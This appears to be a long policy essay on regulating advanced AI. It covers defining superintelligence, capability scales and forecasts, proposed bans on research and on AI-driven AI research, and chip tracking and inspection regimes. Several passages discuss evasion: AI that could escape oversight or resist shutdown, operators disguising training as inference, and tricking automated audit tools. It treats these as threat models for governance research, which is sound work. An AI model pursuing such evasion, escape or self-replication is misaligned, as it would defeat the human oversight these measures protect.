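Even a perfect mathematics test wouldn't show how capable a system is at anything else. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that AI ability doesn't fall on a single scale. An excellent result on an IQ test wouldn't show that a system had broad abilities, and a silly mistake on an easy task wouldn't show that it lacked outstanding general intelligence.

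Suppose a regulator tests a system in eight fields, using scales on which an ordinary adult scores 50, a typical professional in the field scores 100 and a top expert scores 160. The system scores 300 in mathematics, 180 in programming, 150 in scientific knowledge and 110 in writing, but only 80 in visual reasoning, 70 in negotiation, 40 in planning over several months and 30 in learning an unfamiliar job. Has it reached human level?

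| Rule for "above human level" | Result | Forbidden? |
|---|---|---|
| Average score above 100 | 120 | Yes |
| Average above 100, leaving out mathematics | 94 | No |
| Better than typical professionals in most fields | 4 of 8 | No |
| Same rule, but counting writing code and repairing code as separate fields | 5 of 9 | Yes |
| Better than ordinary adults in most fields | 6 of 8 | Yes |
| Better than top experts in most fields | 2 of 8 | No |
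| Better than typical professionals in every field | 4 of 8 | No |

Each of these rules is a reasonable reading of "human level". A company could get a different verdict just by persuading the regulator that programming is one field, not two.

The average is especially fragile because it assumes a point in mathematics is worth the same as a point in negotiation. If the regulator instead averaged the logarithms of the scores, which gives less weight to one very high result, the system would score 94 and be legal. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a formal theory to settle this kind of question. Researchers would define what each scale measures and what type of scale it is, to establish which comparisons between models and tasks make sense.

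Descriptions of the US bill differ in ways that affect whether it would cover this system. The "broad range" wording in Sanders and Casar's summary arguably covers it, because it is strong in four fields. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes a definition that covers AI that exceeds people "across most domains", which this system does compared with ordinary adults but not with top experts. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the bill as covering any system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", which could mean almost anything in the table.

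Scher and colleagues describe superintelligence in their introduction as AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. If a court applied that wording literally, a system would stay legal until it surpassed humans at every task, however dangerous it had already become. MIRI's treaty avoids this problem because inspectors would enforce limits on compute and research without deciding whether a system fits the definition.

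An agreed definition would help the other plans. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64* describes one attempt, a quantitative framework meant to standardise the term AGI and measure how far current AI is from it. The framework's authors include Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus. The choice of fields and weights will always be partly arbitrary, but as with the speed limit, a regulator can accept that if everyone uses the same ones.

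### A common scale

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is the closest thing to a general scale for AI. It builds on the method behind Ho and colleagues' capability scores, which gives each model a capability, C, and each test a difficulty, D, and relates them to the model's score like this:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here *a* measures how sharply the test separates stronger models from weaker ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known results. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%.

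The formula also shows why a nearly perfect score reveals little about a model's capability. If a is 1, a model 3 units above the test's difficulty should score about 95%, and a model 6 units above it should score about 99.8%. The capability gap between these two models is as large as the gap between the weaker one and a model that scores 50%, but a few faulty questions could hide it. The index avoids this problem by adding harder tests to the same scale. It can also compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models' results link the tests.

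GPT-4 scores 125.8 on this index, GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-6 Astra scores 167, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra*. The scores change slightly when Epoch AI updates the index, and OpenAI's o1, for example, has 142.3 in one edition and 142.7 in a later one. These changes are much smaller than the variation in Sol's or Astra's results on a single test, but a company prosecuted for exceeding the limit by 0.3 points would certainly cite them in its defense.

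A bigger difficulty is that the index has no mark for human level, let alone for superintelligence. It ranks AI systems against each other, and Miotti makes the same complaint about benchmarks in general. A government could still ban any system that scored above, say, 180, but it wouldn't know what a system at 180 could do. The best score has recently risen by about 14 points a year, so a regulator that wanted a year's warning would have to start tightening its rules at 166, which Astra has already passed. The index also reduces everything to one number, so the lopsided system in the table might get the same score as a competent all-rounder that posed quite different dangers.

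### Predicting capability before training

Developers can already predict some results using scaling laws, which are observed relationships between the size of a training run and the performance of the resulting model. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI forecast its success rate on a set of programming problems by extrapolating from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. The forecast was accurate, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), though the company found some other abilities harder to predict.

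Miotti told the Future of Life Institute Podcast that scaling laws are useful, but that they are observations without an underlying theory. They don't show at what point a model will program as well as a particular kind of human or start to persuade people.

Ho and colleagues' estimates suggest how large the errors could be. Suppose a regulator knows exactly how much compute a company plans to use but thinks the company's methods are a year less advanced than they are. The regulator's forecast will be as wrong as if it had underestimated the compute sixfold, an error of roughly 30% of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. To prevent this, the company would have to disclose its methods, which are among its most valuable secrets.

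Forecasts based on trends have a similar problem. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR calculated in January 2026 that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. If a law set its limit at ten times the current best horizon, models would reach it in about ten months at the faster rate and in nearly two years at the slower one.

Single tests can give even less warning. When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best leading model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% in July, and Astra scored 62.7% in September. A regulator would have learned little from the test in March, because a test that no model can do is about as uninformative as one that every model can do. Casper and Mindermann note that developers and users often discover unexpected abilities only after a system's release.

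### Testing only for particular dangers

Regulators could test for dangerous abilities instead of general intelligence. These abilities include breaking into networks, helping to make biological weapons and copying itself to other computers. ControlAI's British bill, which Out-Law News describes, already takes this approach. It defines superintelligence by the threat to national security rather than by a level of intelligence. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes a similar definition, covering AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". ControlAI also wants a science that measures intelligence, though the British legislation it supports could work without one.

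This approach has advantages in court, where a prosecutor could show that a system broke into a copy of a bank's network without having to prove that it was more intelligent than the bank's staff. It would also treat the lopsided system in the table more sensibly, since superhuman mathematics needs to be banned only if it lets the system do something dangerous. Some of these tests already compare AI with people quite directly. Casper and Mindermann report that leading models have surpassed PhD-level experts at helping to develop laboratory procedures in virology.

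Capability tests can only show that an ability exists. The worst behaviour that testers find is a lower limit on what a system could do, and Casper and Mindermann say that current tests aren't enough to rule out any given harmful ability. Several developers have admitted that they can't rule out dangerous biological, chemical or cyber abilities in their own models. Testers can get a better estimate of what a model could do by using a version that doesn't refuse requests, giving it tools, or making small changes to its weights. A regulator could reasonably withdraw a licence because a model failed such a test, but it couldn't treat a pass as the robust safety case that ControlAI wants before a licence is granted.

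No safe experiment can directly test whether a system is able to disempower humanity, the other ability that the US bill forbids. Researchers can study components of that ability, such as replicating or resisting shutdown, but Casper and Mindermann caution that the results are evidence about those components and not about whether current systems could cause a full loss of control. Researchers also have to think of a danger before they can test for it.

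The Singapore priorities for this kind of test include drawing out harmful abilities more reliably, detecting rare or suppressed ones, and setting practical thresholds for unacceptable risk. Casper and Mindermann think the work on dangerous abilities may be critical within months. A general science of intelligence would probably take much longer, if it is possible at all.

For the next few years, tests for specific dangers are probably good enough to justify stopping a particular model. They aren't enough to keep everyone below superintelligence for 20 years, because that requires some warning about abilities nobody has thought to test. A rough general measure, such as Miotti's comparison with remote workers, could provide that warning if regulators responded to a model that outperformed the workers by inspecting its developer more closely rather than prosecuting. Small errors in the test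 would then matter much less.

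## Bans on research and on AI that improves AI

MIRI's team and ControlAI both think limits on computation aren't enough. MIRI's draft treaty would also ban some research, and ControlAI would forbid using AI to develop other AI.

As algorithms improve, inspectors enforcing a compute cap have to look for ever smaller groups of chips. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor these computers, and think it would be wrong to try. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly predicts that better algorithms will probably make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware in the long run.

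The team also worries about approaches other than deep learning, the method behind today's large neural networks. Some might need so little computation that a cap would never affect them. People learn from far less data than current AI does, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but consider it unavoidable here.

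### What MIRI's draft would forbid

Article VIII of the draft restricts research that would materially advance towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. It lists four kinds:

- methods of training general-purpose AI that would make it much more capable, or much cheaper to develop
- methods of training outside monitored facilities or getting around the compute thresholds
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
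- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Chips are on the list partly because a data centre with more efficient chips uses less electricity and is easier to hide. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate modelling, is exempt as long as it doesn't advance general abilities.

A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country, would sort restricted research into "controlled" work, which could continue under monitoring, and "banned" work. Countries would have to prevent banned research and could not fund, host, teach or publish it. If a company in one country hired someone in a second country to operate chips in a third, all three governments would be responsible. The division could change the boundaries as AI changed, but the United States or China could veto its changes.

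Nobody has worked out where those boundaries should be. When a reader asked online about the details of Article VIII, a member of the team replied that they had no good answers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) also leaves the question open and covers only how governments could check compliance.

The exemption for specific applications is a particular problem. The inventors of the transformer presented it as a method for machine translation, which looks like a specific application. A committee reviewing the project in advance might easily have approved it, yet the transformer is the team's main example of a discovery that could undermine the treaty. The same reader suggested banning any system that would work well if other researchers copied it into another field. This test would identify the transformer, but only after somebody had tried it in another field.

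### How inspectors would watch researchers

Under Article IX, each country would have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers working near the boundary of banned research, punishes violations, and gives people a secure way to report accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, with the researcher's own government supervising. They could also track where researchers work and place auditors inside high-risk organisations.

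Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge. Governments could regularly interview the companies' technical staff, but not everyone with basic technical knowledge.

Governments could also pay researchers to work on something else. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, helped keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. Paying 5,000 AI researchers $1 million a year each would cost $5 billion a year, a modest sum for a coalition that included the United States and China.

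Scher lists 28 ways to detect or discourage banned research. Whistleblowers could receive rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Auditors could work full-time at AI companies, as government inspectors have at American nuclear power plants since 1978. AI tools could check a company's code and report only violations, so that inspectors wouldn't see its trade secrets. Someone would still have to make sure that the tools had access to all the code and that nobody had tricked them. Other ideas look weaker. Scientists haven't established that polygraphs are reliable for screening, and no country has used its right to a short-notice challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

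Small projects would be very hard to find. About half of the improvements in Barnett's study needed fewer than eight H100s, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably detect every cluster of that size. Inspectors would have a better chance of detecting larger experiments, which researchers often need because many ideas that work in small models fail in big ones.

Scher also expects the law itself to deter research through fear of punishment, social stigma and loss of investment. He informally guesses that a ban would cut worldwide effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, efficiency would grow by about 12% a year instead of tripling. It would then be 57 years, rather than 5.7, before a training run at MIRI's cap could match Grok 4. This estimate probably overstates the slowdown, because rival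 companies duplicate much of each other's work, so a 90% cut in effort would lose less than 90% of the ideas. The remaining effort might also include a well-staffed secret government project.

All of this assumes that people do the research. Governments would meet fewer legal and moral objections to closely monitoring AI systems than human experts, but AI systems are easy to copy and harder to find. Scher's catalogue therefore includes preventing anyone from building or spreading AI that can do AI research. ControlAI proposed a similar rule two years earlier.

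### ControlAI's rule and "found systems"

*A Narrow Path* would forbid AI from having a major role in improving AI. ControlAI wants people to control how fast AI improves, and to prevent anyone from using AI to quickly exceed the plan's other limits. AI could still correct typos or write trivial functions, but a language model couldn't train itself by optimising its own parameters.

In October 2024, a critic argued online that this rule didn't belong in the plan. AI companies would fight it because it interfered with their basic work, and the line between major and minor help was so unclear that the rule would end up either too strict to adopt or too weak to matter. The critic also thought the rule added little safety, because the prediction of a sudden explosion in capability was controversial and other measures would deal better with malicious developers. The critic preferred a less burdensome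 plan based on testing whether developers can keep their systems under control.

ControlAI replied that the rule was narrower than it looked because it applied only to "found systems", meaning AI that developers find through mathematical optimisation, rather than AI or other code that people write. It argued that this covered a very small share of AI activities and left most harmless software alone. The critic pointed out that ChatGPT is a found system, since optimisation produced its weights, and so is nearly every other useful AI.

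The critic was right about this. The definition exempts spreadsheets and hand-written chess programs, which nobody was worried about, but it barely narrows the rule for systems that could do AI research.

Suppose a language model writes the code that a company uses to train its next model. The language model is a found system, so whether the ban applies depends on whether its role is major. Writing one short function probably isn't a major role, and writing the whole program probably is. Most real cases fall in between, such as when an engineer describes each function, accepts the model's version and edits a few lines. The definition of found systems doesn't settle these cases, because the dispute is about how much the model contributed.

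If a model instead generates training data, the rule seems to apply more clearly, because the data directly shapes the new model's weights. The rule would presumably forbid distillation and a lot of reinforcement learning, in which one model often scores another's answers. But developers also use small trained models to remove spam from web pages before training. These filters are found systems too, and they improve the new model by improving its data, so the rule might also forbid them.

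The rule has its oddest effect on automated searches for hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, such as how much to adjust the weights at each step. A hand-written program that tries a thousand combinations and keeps the best one is exempt, even though it improves an AI with no human involvement. A more efficient program might fit a small statistical model to the results so far and use it to choose the next combination. Because mathematical optimisation produces that model, the rule, read literally, could apply to this technique, even though it is closer to ordinary statistics than to ChatGPT.

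### What the rule would forbid in 2026

When the critic wrote, the hard cases involved programmers accepting suggestions from an AI assistant. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

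The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The companies produced these figures themselves, and they have an interest in looking advanced. AI may write a large share of the code but do a much smaller share of the thinking, because routine code takes up a lot of lines. Anthropic used its own models to rate who led the work, and people still supervised the work that Claude led. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that over half of the OpenAI agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026),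 outside researchers Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

Even with these caveats, AI that writes four-fifths of a company's code plays a major role on any sensible reading. ControlAI's rule would now forbid the normal way of working at Anthropic, and probably at its main competitors. The companies would have to go back to writing most of their code by hand, and a regulator would have to decide whether they could keep using code AI had already written.

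The rule would require much greater sacrifices now than in 2024, but the case for it is also stronger. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) examined the letter's claims in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. They found evidence of rapid progress towards full automation, but were much less certain how much it would speed up AI development or how dangerous it would be. They recommend preparing now, partly because a political backlash might otherwise produce badly reasoned measures such as broad bans.

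Some AI researchers want to keep people involved in AI research without a ban. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Meta researchers Weston and Foerster (2025) call self-improving AI "fraught with danger" and say they would rather build AI that works with human researchers, from ideas to experiments. But they also want this collaboration to speed up AI research and lead to superintelligence, so ControlAI would object to the goal as well as the method.

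A regulator could instead forbid AI from leading research but allow it to write code under human direction. By Anthropic's figures, this would affect about a quarter of the company's research work, making it more realistic than a ban on most of its programming. It would also target the feedback loop that ControlAI fears most. But the regulator would need its own definition of "leads" and a way to check who leads each project, because a company could easily list a person as the leader of a project that AI was running.

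### Speech, secrecy and safety research

American courts might strike down parts of a research ban. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not model weights. Classifying AI research to stop its publication would be a "classic prior restraint", which courts presume unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to the public. This is hard to show for a paper that cuts training costs by 20%, even though twenty such papers would together cut them by about 99%.

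In the closest case, from the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program. A district court agreed that his software was speech. The appeal court didn't extend this to object code, the version that only a machine reads, and the Supreme Court never considered the case. The law is still unsettled. A ban on running certain experiments would probably be easier to defend than MIRI's ban on teaching or publishing the results, because it would restrict what people do rather than what they say. Mark and Scher expect courts to be more accepting of rules that require companies to get approval before releasing a model, but say Congress would have to pass a new law.

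Vague boundaries make the legal problem worse, because researchers who can't tell what is illegal may avoid a lot of legal work. But precise boundaries would help secret projects, since a detailed list of banned methods would show them which ones were worth trying. Some of this information would get out even without such a list, because the Research Controls division would have to answer researchers' questions about the boundaries.

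Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the power to track researchers, but argue that superintelligence would threaten freedom much more, because it could leave a handful of people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. They also hope that the restrictions, which may have to be fairly broad within AI, will hardly affect other fields.

A ban could also stop work that makes AI safer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, helps developers make models behave, but it also made chatbots much more useful. MIRI's draft could put such a method in the controlled category, and it allows exemptions for safety evaluations. The problem is more serious for ControlAI's rule, because developers often use one model to train another to refuse dangerous requests. The rule would also forbid using AI to do alignment research. MIRI's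 team wouldn't consider that much of a loss, since it thinks relying on such research is an irresponsible gamble.

### What earlier research bans achieved

*Restricting Dangerous Research* reviews past limits on nuclear, cryptographic, chemical and biological research for lessons about AI. Nuclear secrecy is the most encouraging example. Around 1940, physicists reportedly led by Leo Szilard withheld several papers, including one showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they never got enough of. After the war, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private company discovered it.

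Mark and Scher note that nine countries have nuclear weapons and that there are no widely publicised reports of anyone else having them. Secrecy can't be the only reason for this, because a group that knew exactly how to build a bomb would still need uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to make. By contrast, someone with a new training algorithm might need only eight chips to test it.

Encryption is a closer match because it is also software that people can develop cheaply and sell. The US restricted it as a military technology until 1996 and, over the decades, placed secrecy orders on hundreds of patents related to cryptography. Scher and colleagues cite these rules as legal precedents for a research ban. The rules are much weaker evidence that such a ban would work, since strong encryption is now built into ordinary phones and web browsers.

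Biologists have sometimes restricted their own research. After a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, they adopted voluntary guidelines that ruled out certain experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. Many countries also prohibit human germline editing for reproduction, which means changing an embryo's genes in a way its descendants would inherit. The tools are cheap and widely available, but very few scientists are known to have tried it. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited, and a court later sent him to prison.

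Germline editing shows that a ban can hold fairly well against something many laboratories could do, at least when most scientists disapprove and there is little money in it. AI companies have far more money at stake, and many of their researchers want to continue. He Jiankui's experiment violated the ban, but the ban survived because other scientists condemned him and did not follow his example. If MIRI's team is right about superintelligence, a ban on building it could not survive even one violation.

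## Finding AI chips and checking what they are used for

Governments can't watch every researcher, but training a large model takes many chips, which inspectors can count. MIRI's draft treaty relies on this. Governments would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, move all but the smallest clusters into monitored sites, and check what the chips there are used for. Aguirre would rely more on controls built into the chips.

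### Finding existing chips

Large data centres are hard to hide. An H100 draws 700 watts, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much electricity as a small city. Satellites can detect the substations, the transmission lines and the waste heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. They suggest that inspectors might also visit every aluminium smelter, because smelters need similar power lines and somebody could have converted one into a secret data centre.

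Smaller clusters call for ordinary detective work. Owners would have to declare their chips, and officials would compare the declarations with several years of sales records from chip makers, server companies and distributors. They could interview the technicians who build and cool data centres, and police could pose as buyers or sellers of undeclared chips. The treaty's appendix on locating chips sets a schedule based on the size of the cluster:

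| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to perform 10^24 FLOP | Registered by | Main ways to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | About a day or less | Day 1 | Satellite images, power use, public reports |
| Over 1,000 | Up to 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, interviews with builders, site visits |
| Over 100 | Up to 117 days | Day 100 | Sales records, enquiries at start-ups and research groups |
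| Over 16 | Up to 2 years | Year 2 | Declarations, sting operations, black-market monitoring |

The schedule gives owners of undeclared clusters some time to break the rules. A cluster of just under 1,000 chips could perform about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP before day 100, which is more than eight times the treaty's cap but less than half of what GPT-4 took to train. A bigger problem is that the treaty's Article V gives countries only 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above 16 chips, while the appendix allows two years for the smallest ones. The appendix is probably more realistic, but even its first deadlines assume that governments started tracking large clusters before the treaty took effect.

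Most AI chips sit in relatively few large sites, so governments could register the majority within days. New chips will soon outnumber today's, but Scher and colleagues would still pursue the old chips that remain unregistered, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

Insiders could help expose violations, so the treaty would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. It would not pay them, since other countries might see payment as bribing their citizens. For US export controls, however, the Senate has passed a bill that would give people who report chip smuggling 10% to 30% of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

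### Following new chips

New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and probably only two or three of its plants can run the process that most AI chips use. Two or three companies dominate the special memory these chips need. Smuggling and China's own chip industry make tracking harder, but inspectors would still have few factories to watch.

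Under the treaty, inspectors would monitor AI chips from fabrication through packaging, assembly, sale and installation. A factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Countries would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips and wait for approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction, so that nobody could report chips as broken and then secretly repair them.

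### The 16-chip limit

The treaty requires monitoring of any "covered chip cluster", a set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power. An owner could keep two standard servers with eight H100s each, but a third in the same building would exceed the limit. Chips in different places count as one cluster if they work on the same task, or if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than an internet connection outside a data centre.

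Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect very few individuals. Large data centres would stay where they are, under the same owners, with monitoring added. Owners of clusters below 1,000 chips would have to move them to a monitored site and use them remotely, much as cloud customers already do. Every 90 days, each country would update its register of chips, which would include serial numbers where available.

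The limit would affect more people as hardware gets cheaper. *Keep the Future Human* cites a finding that the cost of a given amount of computing power falls by about 30% a year. At that rate, 16 H100-equivalents would cost around $14,000 after ten years, and many hobbyists could afford them. The treaty's ban on research into better chips should slow the fall in cost. But Scher and colleagues expect that the limit may have to be lowered, perhaps to eight H100-equivalents, and the smallest clusters it covers would then be even harder to find.

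### Telling training from inference

MIRI's treaty lets people keep running existing models, so inspectors have to distinguish this from training new ones. With 2025 methods, the clearest difference is how much the chips communicate. During a large training run, thousands of chips must constantly share their adjustments to the weights so that they all work on the same model. A trained model can run on a small group of chips that exchanges little data with other groups. If inspectors allow only slow cables between the groups, the site can serve customers but can't easily train a large model.

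The treaty would also let its technical body limit the speed of the chips or the precision of their arithmetic. But these methods may not work for long. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that several of them, including limits on the links between chips, depend on how developers currently pre-train language models. It also warns that a state running its own data centres might disguise training as inference. Reinforcement learning already makes the two harder to tell apart, because the model spends much of its training time writing answers, as it does for customers.

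If inspectors can't be confident about what chips are being used for, the treaty requires the owner to switch them off and inspectors to keep checking that they stay off. This needs very little new technology. Countries with poor verification tools would lose the use of some of their chips, but the poor tools wouldn't necessarily allow prohibited training. The rule would also give data centre owners a strong reason to help develop better tools.

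### One inspection

Suppose a company declares a site with 20,000 H100s and says the chips only run a chatbot it trained before the treaty. At full speed, they could perform 10^24 FLOP in 14 hours, so an annual visit would be useless. Inspectors would have to stay on site, helped by tamper-proof cameras and sensors that measure power, heat and network traffic.

Inspectors start by comparing the chips' serial numbers with the register. They trace the cables to confirm that groups of chips have only slow links to each other. The power meters should show no more than about 14 megawatts for the chips, plus whatever the cooling and other equipment use. A much higher reading would suggest undeclared hardware.

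The company also provides a log of everything the chips have done. Inspectors choose pieces of it at random, run the same work again on a machine they trust, and see whether the results match. If a fraction *p* of the logged work is false and they check *n* pieces, the chance of finding at least one false entry is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If the company secretly uses 1% of its computing for training, inspectors have a 63% chance of finding a false entry with 100 checks and a 95% chance with 300. At 1%, the secret run would need 58 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, so inspectors would have time for many more checks. A company that diverted only 0.1% would be harder to catch, but it would need 19 months to do the same amount of training.

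These numbers are encouraging, but they hold only if the log covers every chip, the choice of pieces is truly random, and a rerun always exposes a false entry. The same AI program can give slightly different results on different machines, so inspectors would have to allow for small differences. They could easily allow too much and miss cheating, or allow too little and accuse honest companies.

The company could keep much of its information secret. Inspectors can count chips and measure power without reading customers' conversations. Rerunning a computation requires the model's weights and the original input, but a sealed machine inside the building could do this and report only whether the results match. Military and intelligence sites could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors.

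A company that wanted to train a new model with more than 10^22 FLOP would have to show American and Chinese inspectors all its code and training data before they approved the run. The inspectors couldn't take any data away, but they could remember a clever method, and the treaty's technical body would pass everything it learned to both governments. Because of this, a company in a third country might well decide not to train the model.

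Nuclear inspectors already use similar equipment. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and over 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities worldwide. A camera can show that a container of uranium hasn't moved, but a chip looks the same whether it is answering questions or training a new model. AI inspectors would therefore depend much more on logs and measurements.

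None of this reveals an undeclared site. A country that suspects one can request a challenge inspection, and the host must let inspectors in within 24 hours of approval. But approval requires consensus in the treaty's Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China. These two countries have the most reason to distrust each other, and as drafted, either could block an inspection on its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, but the other country would then have to rely on its own spies and satellites.

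### Aguirre's controls inside the chip

Aguirre's controls would reduce the need for inspectors. Each chip would hold a secret cryptographic key that it could use to sign messages, so that the remote governor, by default the company that sold the chip, would know which chip it was dealing with. *Keep the Future Human* describes five uses for this:

| Mechanism | How it works | Maturity in late 2026 |
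|---|---|---|
| Location checks | The governor establishes roughly where a chip is | In use as monitoring software; not proven against a determined state |
| Allow-listed connections | A chip can exchange data only with other chips on an approved list | Concept |
| Metered use | A chip stops after a set amount of work unless the governor renews its permission | Concept for AI chips; in use for some other hardware |
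| Speed limits | A chip or cluster can't run a model faster than a set rate | Concept |
| Attested training | The chips produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and compute behind a model | Concept for large runs, though current chips have some of the necessary security features |

The location check relies on the speed of light. A station sends a message to the chip and times the signed reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the station. Such a reply to a station in Singapore would show that the chip is not in mainland China. A slow network can make a chip seem further away than it is, but it cannot make it seem nearer.

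An allow-list would limit the size of a cluster, and so the size of a training run. It could also limit a model's speed, since a model can only use as many chips as can communicate with each other.

Metered use works like a prepaid card. Intel and IBM already sell hardware with features that customers can pay to unlock later. For AI chips, much depends on how often permission must be renewed. In a week, 1,000 H100s running at full speed can perform 6 × 10^23 FLOP, more than half of MIRI's cap, so a governor that renewed permission weekly might act too late. Hourly renewal would be safer, but a fault at the governor could then quickly shut down hospitals and businesses that relied on AI. Several governors could share the job, with each chip needing permission from, say, three out of five.

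Attested training would be the most valuable of the five for a compute cap. It could replace a company's own estimate of its training compute with a proof that outsiders could check. It would also show what data the company used, though not, by itself, whether a person or another AI had written it.

Aguirre argues that existing chips could run a first version of these controls, pointing out that phone makers use similar features to lock stolen phones remotely. But a thief with one phone has far fewer resources than a government with a building full of chips. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate by Aarne, Fist and Withers that controls able to withstand a capable state cheating in secret would take two to five years to develop, while weaker versions might take only months. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress since that estimate, so they still expected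 the stronger controls to take another two to five years.

Governments would then have to deploy the controls. Replacing old chips might take four years. Scher and colleagues hope that adding controls to existing chips would take only one or two, provided governments already know where the chips are. If serious work began at the end of 2026, robust controls might therefore become widespread between about 2030 and 2034. The Oxford report's estimate of a few years for data centre rules was similarly hopeful.

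### Location tracking in American law

The United States may soon require some kind of chip tracking for a different reason, to stop companies smuggling chips to China. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require tracking for advanced AI chips sent abroad. It would also make manufacturers report credible information about diverted chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Senate had included the measure in its version of the annual defence bill by November 2026. By early December, the last lawmaker whose approval the measure needed had agreed to keep it in the final version, but Congress still had to pass the bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia,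 chip sales*.

The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether chip tracking is feasible. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do it. Nvidia has since announced that companies outside the US that rent out its chips must adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the chips' location for government audits. This makes the industry's claim that tracking may be infeasible hard to believe, although it doesn't show that the software would stop a determined smuggler.

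The bill might still produce something much weaker than Aguirre's location check, because it would accept inspections or a company's own statements instead of signals from the chip. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that signals would be the hardest option to evade, and that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, also found them the cheapest. The bill also wouldn't let anyone switch off a chip found in the wrong place. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require an advanced chip to verify a licence before it could connect, which would be close to Aguirre's metered use.

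A draft US export rule would encourage something like an allow-list. Gamereactor's *U.S legislation to force foreign investment when purchasing AI chips*, relaying a Reuters report, says that even sales of fewer than 1,000 chips might need a licence unless the manufacturer monitored how they were used and prevented the buyer from linking them together. The rule wasn't final and would cover exports rather than chips in American data centres.

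### Secrets, tampering and surveillance

*Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) argues that a chip's location reveals little by itself. A chip in Singapore might be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. This is a good objection to relying on location alone, but inspectors under MIRI's plan would also check what the chip was doing.

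Hoefer also worries that users could route location signals through other networks, and that a tracking system would give attackers a map of sensitive sites. Rerouting could fool a system that relied on internet addresses, but if the system timed a chip's replies, rerouting would only make the chip seem further away. The danger of attack is harder to dismiss, especially for controls that can switch chips off. Anyone who took over those controls could disable a country's AI, and a government that held them could use them against critics or business rivals.

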